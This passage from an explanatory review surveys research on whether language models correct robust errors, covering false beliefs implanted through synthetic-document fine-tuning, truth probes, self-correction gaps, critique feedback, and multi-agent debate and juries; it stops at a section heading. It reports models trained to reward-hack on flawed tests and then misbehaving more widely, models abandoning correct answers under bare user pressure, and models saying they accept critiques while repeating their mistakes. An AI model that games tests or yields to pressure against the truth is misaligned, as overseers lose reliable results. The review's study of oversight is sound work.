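Neptune's year is really about 165 Earth years. A model that has learned this figure and calculates the year using the false law of gravity will get a result that contradicts it. The invented documents can include explanations for such contradictions, which is one reason the researchers implanted detailed stories instead of single sentences. But the documents can't cover every consequence of a different law of gravity.

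The model with the gravity belief used the false law to solve physics problems and even to estimate how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to critique a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. Similarly, when models saw the full true and false accounts side by side, they mostly didn't choose the false one if it was egregious.

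These results partly support the philosophical claim that coherence removes errors connected to many other beliefs. But the people who discussed an AI that believes 222 + 222 = 555 expected it to keep saying "555" while using 444 in its calculations. The gravity model instead used the false law in calculations and rejected it when asked to check it. One likely reason is that wrong answers had no consequences for the model in these tests, so nothing forced it to give up the false law.

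False beliefs tended to last better when the model had given the false answer a higher probability before training. On most measures, that initial probability explained roughly 60% of the variation in how well a belief took hold. In some cases, criticism worked somewhat better when the researchers told the model that another model had written the false text.

### Evidence instead of argument

Claude could only talk to the model, with no documents to show it and no way to run a test. Slocum and colleagues also tried giving the model evidence, by making it appear that the model had searched the web and found a page with the true account. This reduced false belief substantially, and by much more than pointing out contradictions did.

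The original model also adopted the falsehood when the researchers gave it a page with the false account. For most classes, it did so about as often as the fine-tuned models had adopted the truth. The pages evidently worked because models defer to what looks like a search result, whether or not it is correct. The same false account had the least effect in a system prompt, more when a user stated it confidently, and the most as a web page.

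The experiments on conspiracy theories found something similar in people. A debater who can cite sources may therefore be much better at both correcting errors and creating them, unless someone can establish which sources are genuine. In this experiment, the researchers inserted the web pages into the conversation as text, so the results also don't show whether a model would look for contrary evidence by itself.

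### What probes can detect

A model might keep asserting a false claim while some part of its internal activity still represents the claim as untrue. Researchers look for this with truth probes, which are simple classifiers trained to distinguish a model's internal activity on true statements from its activity on false ones.

Slocum and colleagues trained such a probe on 200 statements about ordinary facts and applied it to the implanted statements. It mostly classified the falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most egregious falsehoods. But it did the same for the models with a false system prompt, and those models often dropped the belief under pressure. So passing this test is weak evidence that a belief will survive an argument.

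They also ran a harder test in which they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. Because some of the implanted facts were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising which facts had been implanted.

This probe picked out most of the implanted falsehoods, but it failed on all the events after the knowledge cutoff and on three of the five before it. For those events, no single direction in the model's internal activity reliably separated the implanted falsehoods from the truth.

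Where the probe succeeded, the model didn't necessarily disbelieve the claim. The invented documents often presented their claims as surprising, and the probe seems to have relied partly on that. It also responded to network features that are active for hypothetical scenarios. So a developer couldn't count on a probe to find natural errors. Nobody would have invented documents to implant them, and the probe would have no labelled examples of similar errors to learn from.

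### Warnings in the training data

If argument doesn't remove a false belief, one could try training the model on text that corrects it. The obvious way is to use documents that state the false claim and also say that it is false. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) trained models on such documents in *Negation Neglect*, and the models came to believe the false claim.

One of their six false claims was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the Olympic 100 metres. According to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* (2026), documents without warnings raised a Qwen model's rate of belief in the six claims from 2.5% to 92.4%. With documents that warned against the claims, models still showed belief 88.6% of the time on average. When the warnings also supplied the truth, for instance that Noah Lyles had won the gold, belief fell to 39.9%.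 A replacement explanation helped readers in the warehouse fire experiment in much the same way.

Mayne and colleagues saw the effect in every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and the newer Kimi K2.5. They argue that training favours treating a claim as true. A model can learn that the claim is false, but this tends not to last through further training. Slocum and colleagues earlier found that labelling their documents as false weakened only the egregious beliefs.

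The models in these experiments did not start out with the false beliefs, so the results are about how models acquire errors rather than how to correct them. But they suggest a risk in training a model to imitate debate transcripts, because a transcript repeatedly states the losing side's claim. Rewarding the model for giving the winning answer instead might avoid this problem.

### Are implanted beliefs like natural errors?

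Whether these results apply to ordinary errors depends on how closely implanted beliefs resemble them. The model may only be acting as if it holds the implanted belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers can't assume a model believes what they trained it on. Checking requires the same uncertain methods as finding out what any other model believes.

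Slocum and colleagues have some evidence that their fine-tuned models were not just role-playing the implanted beliefs. They told an unmodified model to pretend that a falsehood was true, and it did so convincingly under ordinary questioning. It stopped pretending much more often when they told it to scrutinise its reasoning, or when a wrong answer would cause real harm. The fine-tuned models mostly kept asserting the subtle falsehoods and the false events before the cutoff, even when harm would follow.

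Fine-tuning on false documents can also affect much more than one belief. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found that it can make a model worse at telling fact from fiction. After they trained Qwen3-14B on invented documents about the behaviour of AI models, it gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%, and the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance, up from 3%. Such a model might defend an implanted falsehood partly because it has become worse at recognising fiction. The problem was much smaller when they began each document with a special marker, as Slocum and colleagues did, so the problem may have had little effect on the debate results.

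Nutter and colleagues also reduced the damage by training an earlier version of the model, from before it had learned to act as an assistant, and adding the resulting change in weights to the finished model. They used this method to give beliefs to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters. They measured how well the beliefs took hold and what else changed, but not whether the beliefs survived an argument. Such training has other side effects too. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that it leaves marks in a model's internal activity, and *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports that it makes true and false statements harder to separate in that activity.

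*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) gives the best reason to doubt that implanted beliefs are deeply held. Jose and Stastny reused the debate test on the same Llama model, with a belief about reward hacking (earning reward by cheating instead of doing the task). Models that learn to cheat on programming tests often start behaving badly in other ways. Telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case can prevent the wider bad behavior. Jose and Stastny tried to implant the same idea before that training, using about 56,000 invented documents.

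By the usual tests, they succeeded in implanting the belief. The trained model endorsed cheating much more often than the original did, even after four turns of opposing argument. They counted ambiguous answers as failures to show the belief, so these couldn't inflate the result. They then trained the model on programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that it learned to cheat. Unlike the instruction, the implanted belief did not keep the model's other behaviour good. Its scores for bad behaviour were between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents.

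In a further experiment, Jose and Stastny implanted a new association, between cheating and judging actions by their consequences. This one did carry over into later training as intended. They suggest that it is fairly easy to add an association with invented documents, but hard at this scale to override one that the model learned from vastly more text. They tested only one model and one set of problems, and say they haven't established the cause.

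If they are right, a model can defend a belief through a whole debate even though the belief has little influence on what the model learns next. Natural errors that rest on a great deal of training text might then be harder to correct than implanted ones. But many natural errors probably have much weaker support, such as a few mistaken web pages, with no invented experts or statistics. A much simpler argument might correct those errors. The 24 falsehoods were also all claims about the world, so these debates provide little evidence about faulty habits of reasoning.

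## Experiments in which models receive critiques of their own mistakes

Researchers can also study natural errors by giving a model problems with known answers and seeing which ones it gets wrong. Many of these errors are bad reasoning steps, which the experiments with implanted beliefs hardly tested. The simplest remedy is to show the model a critique and ask it to try again.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that models of the time couldn't reliably correct their reasoning without outside information, such as being told that an answer was wrong. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and often revise a mistaken step before they finish.

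### The same mistake in two places

A model may leave a mistake uncorrected because it can't recognise it or because it doesn't check for it. To separate these explanations, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested the same mistake in the user's message and at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. When a user asked for 1 + 1 and added that the answer was 3, the model replied that it was actually 2. When the model's own reply began by giving the answer as 3, the model ended the reply there.

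Tsui calls the gap between these two cases the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the mistake is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message).

After some extra training, Llama 3.1 8B solved 55.6% of school mathematics problems when the mistake was in the user's message and 36.3% when it was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy between the two cases, was about 35% (1 − 0.363/0.556), down from 97% before the training.

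Across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The tests included trivial questions, school problems with inserted errors, and harder problems with actual mistakes made by language models. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, still had a blind spot of 41.4%.

The models corrected the same mistakes when a user presented them, so a lack of knowledge can't explain this gap. Tsui attributes it to the training data, because people who write example answers for training rarely make a mistake and then correct it. In the standard datasets that Tsui examined, the median example had no words such as "wait" or "hold on" that usually introduce a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median example had 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

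If models can correct themselves but lack the habit, a small prompt should be enough to make them do it. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the mistake, the average blind spot fell by 89.3%. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that contained corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. The model had probably learned a habit rather than new knowledge, because more than 98% of those examples were unrelated to mathematics, while two of the three tests were mathematical and the third included trivial sums.

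Tsui also altered two models' internal activity so that they processed their own text more as if a user had written it. The models then corrected more of their mistakes, while random changes of the same size mostly had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activity in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. With reasoning off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the mistakes in its own replies. This rose to 84.3% with reasoning on, and to 86.8% with reasoning off but "Wait" added. Much of reasoning models' advantage on this test therefore comes simply from rechecking their replies.

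These results concern mistakes that Tsui inserted into the models' replies, which the models had no particular reason to believe. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made on their own and left uncorrected, and presented them as coming from a user. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of these. The rest are ambiguous, because a model that misses a mistake both in its own reply and in a user's message may not know the right answer. But an error that disappears when the model writes "Wait" isn't robust, so the robust errors must be among those the models missed.

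The same figures suggest that asking a second copy of the model to review an answer would help, because the answer is presented to it as someone else's, but that the copy would still miss about nine in ten of the mistakes the first copy left uncorrected.

### Critiques from a critic with the answer key

A model that can't find its own mistake might still correct it after reading a good critique. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this under close to ideal conditions in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*. When a model failed to solve a problem, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, read the attempt, the correct answer and, where one existed, a full solution, then wrote a critique. The researchers masked the final answer so the solver couldn't copy it. The solver then tried again, for up to ten rounds.

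One study tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with and without extended reasoning) on nine kinds of task. Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below what a model would have scored if it had used all the feedback it received. Even the best models ended 15–25% below that score on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, and 3–8% below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

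The critiques did help. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the 2024 AIME problems (22 of 30) with full critiques, compared with about 47% (14 of 30) when it learned only that its answer was wrong. OpenAI's o4-mini, which agreed with human annotators 96% of the time, classified the problems that Claude still got wrong after ten rounds. Depending on the task, it attributed 63–100% of them to Claude's failure to use the feedback, and most of the others to bad feedback.

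On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that is told whenever its answer is wrong can get the right one by its fourth attempt just by never repeating an answer. But models often went back to the same one or two wrong options round after round.

The hardest task for every model was multiplying five-digit numbers in base 16, where 8 + 8 is written 10. None got more than 20% right after ten rounds, although both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at the same task in decimal. The critic was also worse at base 16, which limited how well the models could be expected to do, but they fell short of even that lower limit. One plausible reason is that the models have a firm habit of using decimal arithmetic, which a critique can correctly describe as a fault without removing it.

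Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations. It made little difference whether the exchange was presented as a conversation or one long prompt, or how familiar a question's subject was, as estimated from Wikipedia page views. Making the models' answers more random produced more variety but few extra correct answers. Drawing 25 answers and discarding any the model had already tried worked better and closed some of the gap, but this method requires knowing for certain that the earlier answers were wrong.

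Confidence was the best predictor of whether a model would correct its mistake. The researchers measured it by sampling 50 answers to the same question and checking how much they varied in meaning. Models corrected 40–80% of their initial mistakes when the answers varied a lot, but almost none when the answers were nearly all the same.

This fits the Bayesian picture, in which a confident reasoner needs many refutations to change its answer. But the models produced the 50 answers after reading the feedback, so a model that repeated its wrong answer all 50 times had already resisted the critique. The result may therefore show little about how confident the model was beforehand. *Feedback Friction* does not establish the underlying mechanism.

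It also leaves open whether the models rejected the critiques or accepted them but couldn't make the corrections. A student can agree with every comment on a failed proof and still be unable to write a correct one. The developer gets a wrong answer in both cases, but the cause affects what to try next, because better arguments might persuade a model that rejected a critique but won't give it a skill it lacks.

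### Agreeing with a critique and repeating the mistake

When the researchers asked, the solvers responded in more than 95% of cases that they understood the feedback and in more than 96% that they would update their view, but they then failed to use the feedback.

Jadad (2026), in *AI Knows What's Wrong But Cannot Fix It*, describes something similar in long conversations with seven commercial AI systems. The conversations covered a skin diagnosis, a large investment and a public interview, and Jadad named the systems' mistakes as they appeared. In the medical case, a patient had responded to an antifungal drug, which indicated a fungal infection, but the model kept listing other possible diagnoses. It wrote that it was ignoring evidence that already settled the question, then produced another list with more caveats. Jadad reports the same cycle in all seven systems.

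These observations had no comparison group that received a different kind of correction, and the same person held the conversations and decided when a mistake had recurred. The decisions also had no answer that anyone could check at the time, so some of the supposed mistakes are open to dispute. When Jadad asked several systems why they kept looping, they attributed it to their training, but a model's account of its own workings is weak evidence. Jadad presents the series as a source of hypotheses.

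A critique can even make a mistake more likely by repeating it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured this in very small models using software tools. In a code-repair test, a model with 360 million parameters assigned a particular call 9% of the probability across a fixed list of candidate actions before seeing that call fail, and 86% afterwards. When the model took its most likely action, the rate at which it exactly reproduced the failed call rose from zero to only 10%. The effect appeared with several kinds of error message, so the wording of any one message doesn't explain it. Models this small are poor evidence about large ones, but a critique does show the model the wrong answer again, much as the documents with warnings did in the work on negation neglect.

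### Giving way to bad arguments

Models also give up correct answers. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and selected cases where two models disagreed. The model under test was right and its challenger wrong in about half of these cases, and the reverse was true in the rest. The challenge appeared either as a user's next message or beside the original answer in a new conversation, where the model had to choose the better answer.

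The table shows how often models switched to the challenger's answer, averaged over the eight.

| Form of the challenge | Switched from right to wrong | Switched from wrong to right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both arguments side by side | 31% | 56% | 25 |
| Full argument in a follow-up message | 45% | 66% | 21 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is …" | 43% | 65% | 22 |
| "The answer should be …" | 76% | 93% | 17 |

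All of the eight models except GPT-4o mini conceded more readily to an argument in a follow-up message than to the same argument shown side by side with their own. Wording also affected how often models switched answers when the follow-up gave no reasons. They switched 84.5% of the time when the user just said what the answer should be, compared with 24% when the user formally asked them to assess an answer and weigh it against their earlier analysis.

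Counting concessions would make that last message look like the best way to correct a model, since it removed 93% of the errors. It is the worst in the table for accuracy, because it removed most of the correct answers too. Llama 3.3 70B is an extreme case. It gave up 97.8% of its wrong answers and 97.5% of its right ones. If it starts out right half the time, the chance that it is right after conceding is

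0.978 / (0.978 + 0.975) ≈ 0.501.

The model's concession does not indicate who was right. With the two arguments side by side, the corresponding figure is 0.697 / (0.697 + 0.434), or about 62%, which is an improvement but still not reliable.

The quality of the argument had some effect, so the models weren't merely obeying the challenges. Another model scored 319 of the exchanges and tended to rate successful challenges as better reasoned than the original answers, and failed challenges as worse. The models also always gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, though only slightly in Llama's case.

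Llama 3.3 70B, which changed its answer after a user's bare assertion, was also one of the models that got stuck in the feedback experiments despite careful critiques. The likely reason is that the user's message contained an answer to adopt, while the critics' final answers were masked, so the model had to repair its own reasoning, which is much harder than repeating an answer. A model that adopts the right answer to one problem may therefore keep the faulty reasoning that produced the wrong one and repeat the mistake on the next problem.

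### Training a model to accept only good arguments

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, found that models trained only to resist persuasion also resist good arguments, and that models trained only to accept persuasion also accept bad arguments. They tried to train models to resist bad arguments and accept good ones at the same time.

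Two small models discussed trivia questions, such as which singer recorded three James Bond themes. At each turn the researchers collected several possible replies and followed the conversation from each. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus the points of all the replies that came after it. If one model had correctly said Shirley Bassey and the other suggested Paul McCartney, "I disagree" would usually score better than "You're right". If the first model had said McCartney and the other suggested Bassey, giving way would score better. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of cases where the model should resist and cases where it should yield.

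On a test with both kinds of case, average accuracy across three models rose from 48.9% to 63.9%. Llama 3.1 70B stopped changing its answers when a user merely asked if it was sure, and its rate of accepting misinformation fell by 38 percentage points.

The training used an answer key, which the trained model doesn't have for new questions. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the model instead switched answers when it had given the proposed answer a high probability and its own answer a low one. This rule is sensible when the model is unsure, and it explains how the model can tell many good challenges from bad ones. But with a robust error, the model gives its wrong answer a high probability and the correct answer a low one, so under this rule it should keep the wrong answer. Such training helps a model switch to correct answers that it already gives some probability, but it could make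 the model's most confident mistakes harder to correct.

### Critiques of critiques

If a model can't be trusted to act on a critique, a person or another model could check the critique. Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this form of recursive oversight in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They reason that checking a critique might be easier than writing it, and that the same might hold at each higher level. In their procedure, the critic at each level receives two outputs from the level below, weighs them and gives its own answer to the original question.

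On mathematics questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, Qwen2.5-7B was right 46.1% of the time, and people working alone did worse. People who critiqued the model's answers reached 53.1%. When the model critiqued its own answers first, its accuracy was 47.7%, and people who judged those critiques reached 56.3%. In an English test with a larger Qwen model, people also took less time to judge critiques than to critique answers, about 15 minutes instead of 22.

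Models that checked their own work mostly failed to improve on their first answers. The next table shows how often two of these models reached a correct final answer, depending on whether the two outputs they received were correct.

| Model and inputs | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, both right | 64.3% | 89.8% | 92.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, one right | 42.3% | 46.5% | 51.1% |
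| Gemma 2 9B, both wrong | 13.6% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, both right | 98.4% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, one right | 55.5% | 55.7% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, both wrong | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

With one right and one wrong input, neither model did much better than chance at picking the right one, at any level. With two wrong inputs, they almost never found the right answer. Higher levels didn't help, since a critic that reads two mistaken critiques sees even more text supporting the mistake. These models are small by 2026 standards and had no special training in critique, so better critics would surely choose better between a right answer and a wrong one, but it is less clear that they would recover when every input contains the same error.

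The choice of questions also favoured the method. In the experiments with people, Wen and colleagues left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, because its answers would all be the same. In a separate analysis of questions that were hard for the models, they again kept only those that a model had answered correctly at least once in ten attempts. This makes sense for studying how critics choose between answers, but it excludes the questions on which a model is consistently wrong.

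The case for stacking checks rests on multiplication. Suppose each of three checks catches 60% of errors, and so misses 40%. If they miss errors independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064,

or 6.4%. If a single blind spot governs all three, they miss the same errors, and 40% get through. A tenth check would make no difference in that case, whereas ten independent ones would let through about one error in 10,000.

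Partial overlap is almost as bad. Say that no check can see 30% of errors, and that each check independently catches six in seven of the others. Each one still catches 0.7 × 6/7 = 60% overall, so tests of single checks would look the same as before. But three of them together miss

0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)³ ≈ 0.302,

or about 30%.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of three independent checks wrongly objects to 10% of correct answers, and one objection is enough to reject an answer, together they reject 27% of correct answers (1 − 0.9³). When the checks share a blind spot, adding more of them can raise false alarms while catching few additional errors. To predict whether this will happen, a developer needs to record which errors the checks miss together, as well as how many each one misses.

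## Experiments in which copies or peers of a model debate one another

In multi-agent debate, several models are meant to correct one another without a separate judge. Each model answers a question alone, reads the others' answers and reasoning, and then answers again. No model is assigned a side to defend. After a few rounds, the group's most common answer becomes the final one.

Debate among copies or peers of a model can work well when one model makes an error that the others don't. Errors they all share are the hardest to correct, because no model argues against the false claim and their agreement looks like confirmation. A debate with assigned sides at least requires one debater to argue against the claim.

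### Random and systematic errors

Taking a majority vote over a model's answers removes random errors but reinforces systematic ones, as it does when people are asked a question repeatedly. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right 60% of the time on one question and 40% of the time on another. The majority of 101 independent samples is then right about 98% of the time on the first question and 2% on the second.

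Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of each kind reasoning models make. They usually sampled at least 30 answers to each question and worked out the average answer. Bias is the distance between that average and the right answer, and variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around the average. Together they make up the whole error:

error = bias² + variance.

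For the two questions above, let the right answer be (1, 0) and the wrong one (0, 1). If the model is right 60% of the time, its average answer is (0.6, 0.4). On one of the measures that Hägele and colleagues used, bias² is then 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 and the variance is 0.48, so variance accounts for 60% of the error. If the model is right 40% of the time, bias² is 0.72 and the variance is still 0.48, or 40% of the error. A model's errors can therefore include a large share of variance without any guarantee that voting will help.

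Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, programming and safety questions. They found no fixed split of error between bias and variance, but variance made up most of the error on the questions where models reasoned longest. Even on a single question, a model's longer attempts were much less consistent than its shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

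Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and tended to become more random on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. So resampling can remove much of the error on long, hard problems, but not robust errors, which are part of the bias. They also worry that bias from badly specified training objectives will dominate as models improve. A judge with a systematic error would create such an objective.

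### Why copies tend to agree

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, gave an early mathematical account of shared errors in these debates. They assume that a model infers an underlying idea from the question and the other models' messages, then bases its answer on that idea. Each message shifts the odds towards the ideas that would make the message likely.

Suppose a model starts with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the right idea, then reads five messages defending a wrong one. If it counts each message as separate evidence, twice as likely to appear if the idea it defends were true, the odds become 10/2⁵ = 10/32, or about 3 to 1 against the right idea. This update would be reasonable if the messages came from five independent witnesses, but not if they came from five copies that share a misconception.

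Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical copies grows, the chance that another round of debate changes the group's favoured idea approaches zero. They also prove that expected accuracy falls as more of the models share a misconception.

In one test of majority influence, models received eleven answers to a question, and the number supporting a randomly chosen answer varied. The more support that answer had, the more likely the models were to repeat it.

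Debate among six copies of GPT-3.5 raised scores from 53% to 88% on arithmetic, but only from 61% to 63% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. One plausible reason for the gap is that the copies make different errors in arithmetic but repeat the same falsehoods, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

Estornell and Liu then changed what the models read between rounds. They kept the most varied and relevant replies, and had a model list the misconceptions in each one, refute them and rewrite the reply. This raised the TruthfulQA score to 69%, but the method can only correct misconceptions that the refuting model recognises.

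### Belief entrenchment in Fibonacci Nim

*From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) studies debate in games with a provably best move. In Fibonacci Nim, two players take stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The first player may take any number except the whole pile. After that, each player may take at most twice as many as the opponent just took.

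To find the best first move, a player writes the pile as a sum of Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on), with no two adjacent in the sequence, and takes the smallest number in that sum. A pile of 20 is 13 + 5 + 2, so the best move is to take 2. The opponent may then take at most 4, which isn't enough to remove the 5.

The researchers measured a model's belief in a move by sampling 20 responses, and called the move strongly consistent if it appeared in more than half of them. After three rounds of debate, every strongly consistent move had become more common, whether it was right or wrong. In one game of ordinary Nim, an agent proposed the best move, but the group still settled on a losing one.

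Oh and colleagues describe this with a formula for two agents. If p is the current share of responses that choose a move, and p₀ was its share before the debate, then its share after the next round is

p² + 2p(1 − p) × p₀.

The term p² is the chance that both agents already choose the move. The rest covers cases where only one does, and assumes that the move then wins with probability p₀. The formula gives these shares for a popular and an unpopular move:

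| Before the debate | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 85% | 90% |
| 30% | 22% | 15% | 10% |

The formula does not include the move's quality, yet it fits the measured shares closely. The average residual is −2.5%, though positive and negative residuals cancel in that average. The fit suggests that popularity mattered more than the quality of the arguments, at least for these models in this game.

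The proposed remedy has two parts. Before choosing a move, the model restates the rules and writes down a general strategy. Each agent then gets its own version of the prompt, so that they approach the position differently. The first part alone raised the share of best moves in Fibonacci Nim from 37% to 47%, averaged over five models, before any debate. Across the games, the full method's win rate was 19.0% higher than that of standard debate. Giving the agents different prompts also worked better than giving them all the same improved one.

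The method helped much less with Chomp, a game with no known general strategy, and gave GPT-4o no advantage on common-sense questions. It seems to work by getting models to use a strategy they already know, much as the word "Wait" got models to recheck their replies. A model that is wrong about the strategy would presumably write down the wrong one.

### Debate compared with voting

If a group does better than a single model, the improvement may come from the final vote rather than the discussion. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the two by also taking a vote before the agents saw one another's answers. The table shows the average accuracy of five copies of a model over seven tests, in the version of debate where every agent reads all the others' replies.

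| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which agents count one another's answers. Suppose each of five agents gives the right answer a weight of 6 and the wrong one a weight of 4, and so answers correctly with probability 0.6. On average, three agents give the right answer and two the wrong one. Each agent adds these counts to its weights, which become 9 and 6 on average, and 9/15 is still 0.6. The probability may rise or fall in any one debate. If all five agents answer correctly, for example, it rises to 11/15, or 73%. But its expected value stays the same, a property that makes it a martingale.

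The theorem assumes that agents respond only to how many others gave each answer, and that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it listens to. If agents checked one another's reasoning and sided with the better argument, the first assumption would fail and debate could raise accuracy. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, which suggests that they did little of this.

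This is compatible with belief entrenchment, because average accuracy can stay flat while beliefs become much more entrenched. If the agents give the right answer 70% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, then according to the formula from the Nim study, three rounds move these figures to 90% and 10%. Average accuracy is 50% before and after, but the wrong majorities have become much harder to dislodge.

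Choi and colleagues prove that voting also depends on the models' starting point, because a large enough vote almost always picks the right answer, but only if the models are already more likely to give that answer than any other.

The researchers also tested an artificial version of debate in which agents never abandoned a right answer. Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose to 82.9%, so ordinary debate was losing right answers agents had already found. However, applying this rule requires knowing the answers. When agents instead favoured the previous round's majority answer, accuracy reached about 75–76%, but that rule preserves a shared error as readily as a correct answer.

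### Right answers that give way

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested groups of three models drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared a vote on the models' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, debate lowered accuracy for all ten combinations of models, though sometimes only slightly. The largest drop on any test was from 40.0% to 28.0%, when one Llama and two copies of the weaker Mistral answered general knowledge questions.

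The models often abandoned correct answers after reading a peer's mistaken reasoning, possibly in part because they were instructed to treat the others' reasoning as additional advice and give an updated answer.

Debate did better on school mathematics, where six of the ten groups improved. Perhaps this is because models can check each step of a calculation, as people could with the logic puzzles.

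How much debate changes a model's answers is a poor measure of whether it corrects errors. In *Bias in the Mirror*, Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2025) had two copies of a model argue over a statement, and asked a neutral copy to rate the statement from −10 to 10 before and after the debate. The ratings changed by an average of 8.8 points for a small Llama model but only 0.3 for Qwen2 72B, for which rewording the statement had a larger effect. Most of the statements were political or moral opinions with no answer key, so neither figure measures whether debate made the models more accurate.

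### What seven copies are worth

How much a group can correct depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured this for models that judge which of two replies is better. They formed juries by sampling the same model several times and estimated the correlation between the jurors' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the jurors are always right or wrong together.

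On LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead judges, the correlation was between 0.944 and 0.972 for copies of Qwen3 models and between 0.664 and 0.706 for copies of MiniMax models. Adding jurors barely changed accuracy. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% as a jury of three and 48.2% as a jury of five.

A standard formula converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. If n jurors' errors all have correlation ρ with one another, the average of their votes varies as much as the average of

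n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. For seven jurors with a correlation of 0.95, that is

7 / (1 + 6 × 0.95) = 7 / 6.7 ≈ 1.04.

So seven copies are worth about one juror. A larger jury would hardly help:

| Correlation | Seven jurors are worth | A hundred jurors are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

Lowering the correlation from 0.95 to 0.3 does more for a jury of seven than adding 93 copies.

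### Mixing different models

The obvious way to lower the correlation is to use different models, but when Yang and colleagues tested juries that combined several models, the juries still did worse than they would have if the models' errors had been independent. Models from different companies train on much of the same text, so they may well pick up the same misconceptions. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors also become more alike as models get more capable.

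Mixing models can also add weaker members to a group. When Wynn and colleagues grouped one of each of their three models, debate raised the group's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 57.8% to 63.4%. But GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%, and it also beat the mixed group on the other two tests.

Yang and colleagues found something similar when pairs of judges debated. Pairing Qwen3 4B with the much stronger GLM-5.1 brought accuracy to 89.7%, about the same as the 90.0% GLM-5.1 reached alone. Even the weaker model's apparent gain is uncertain, because the software entered a default verdict whenever it couldn't parse a reply, and nobody recorded how often that happened. Pairs of models from the same family gained little.

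Giving copies of one model different roles takes fewer resources. Choi and colleagues had copies of Qwen2.5 7B act as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer on medical questions. Two rounds of debate reached 84.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a vote. With a different set of roles on school mathematics, debate reached 80.3%, compared with 93.7% for a vote.

These results suggest that debate works better among peers of similar ability that make different mistakes, but a developer can identify such peers only by testing them on questions with known answers. None of the experiments tested whether a different model can persuade a group to give up an error that all its members hold firmly.

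### Combining correlated evidence

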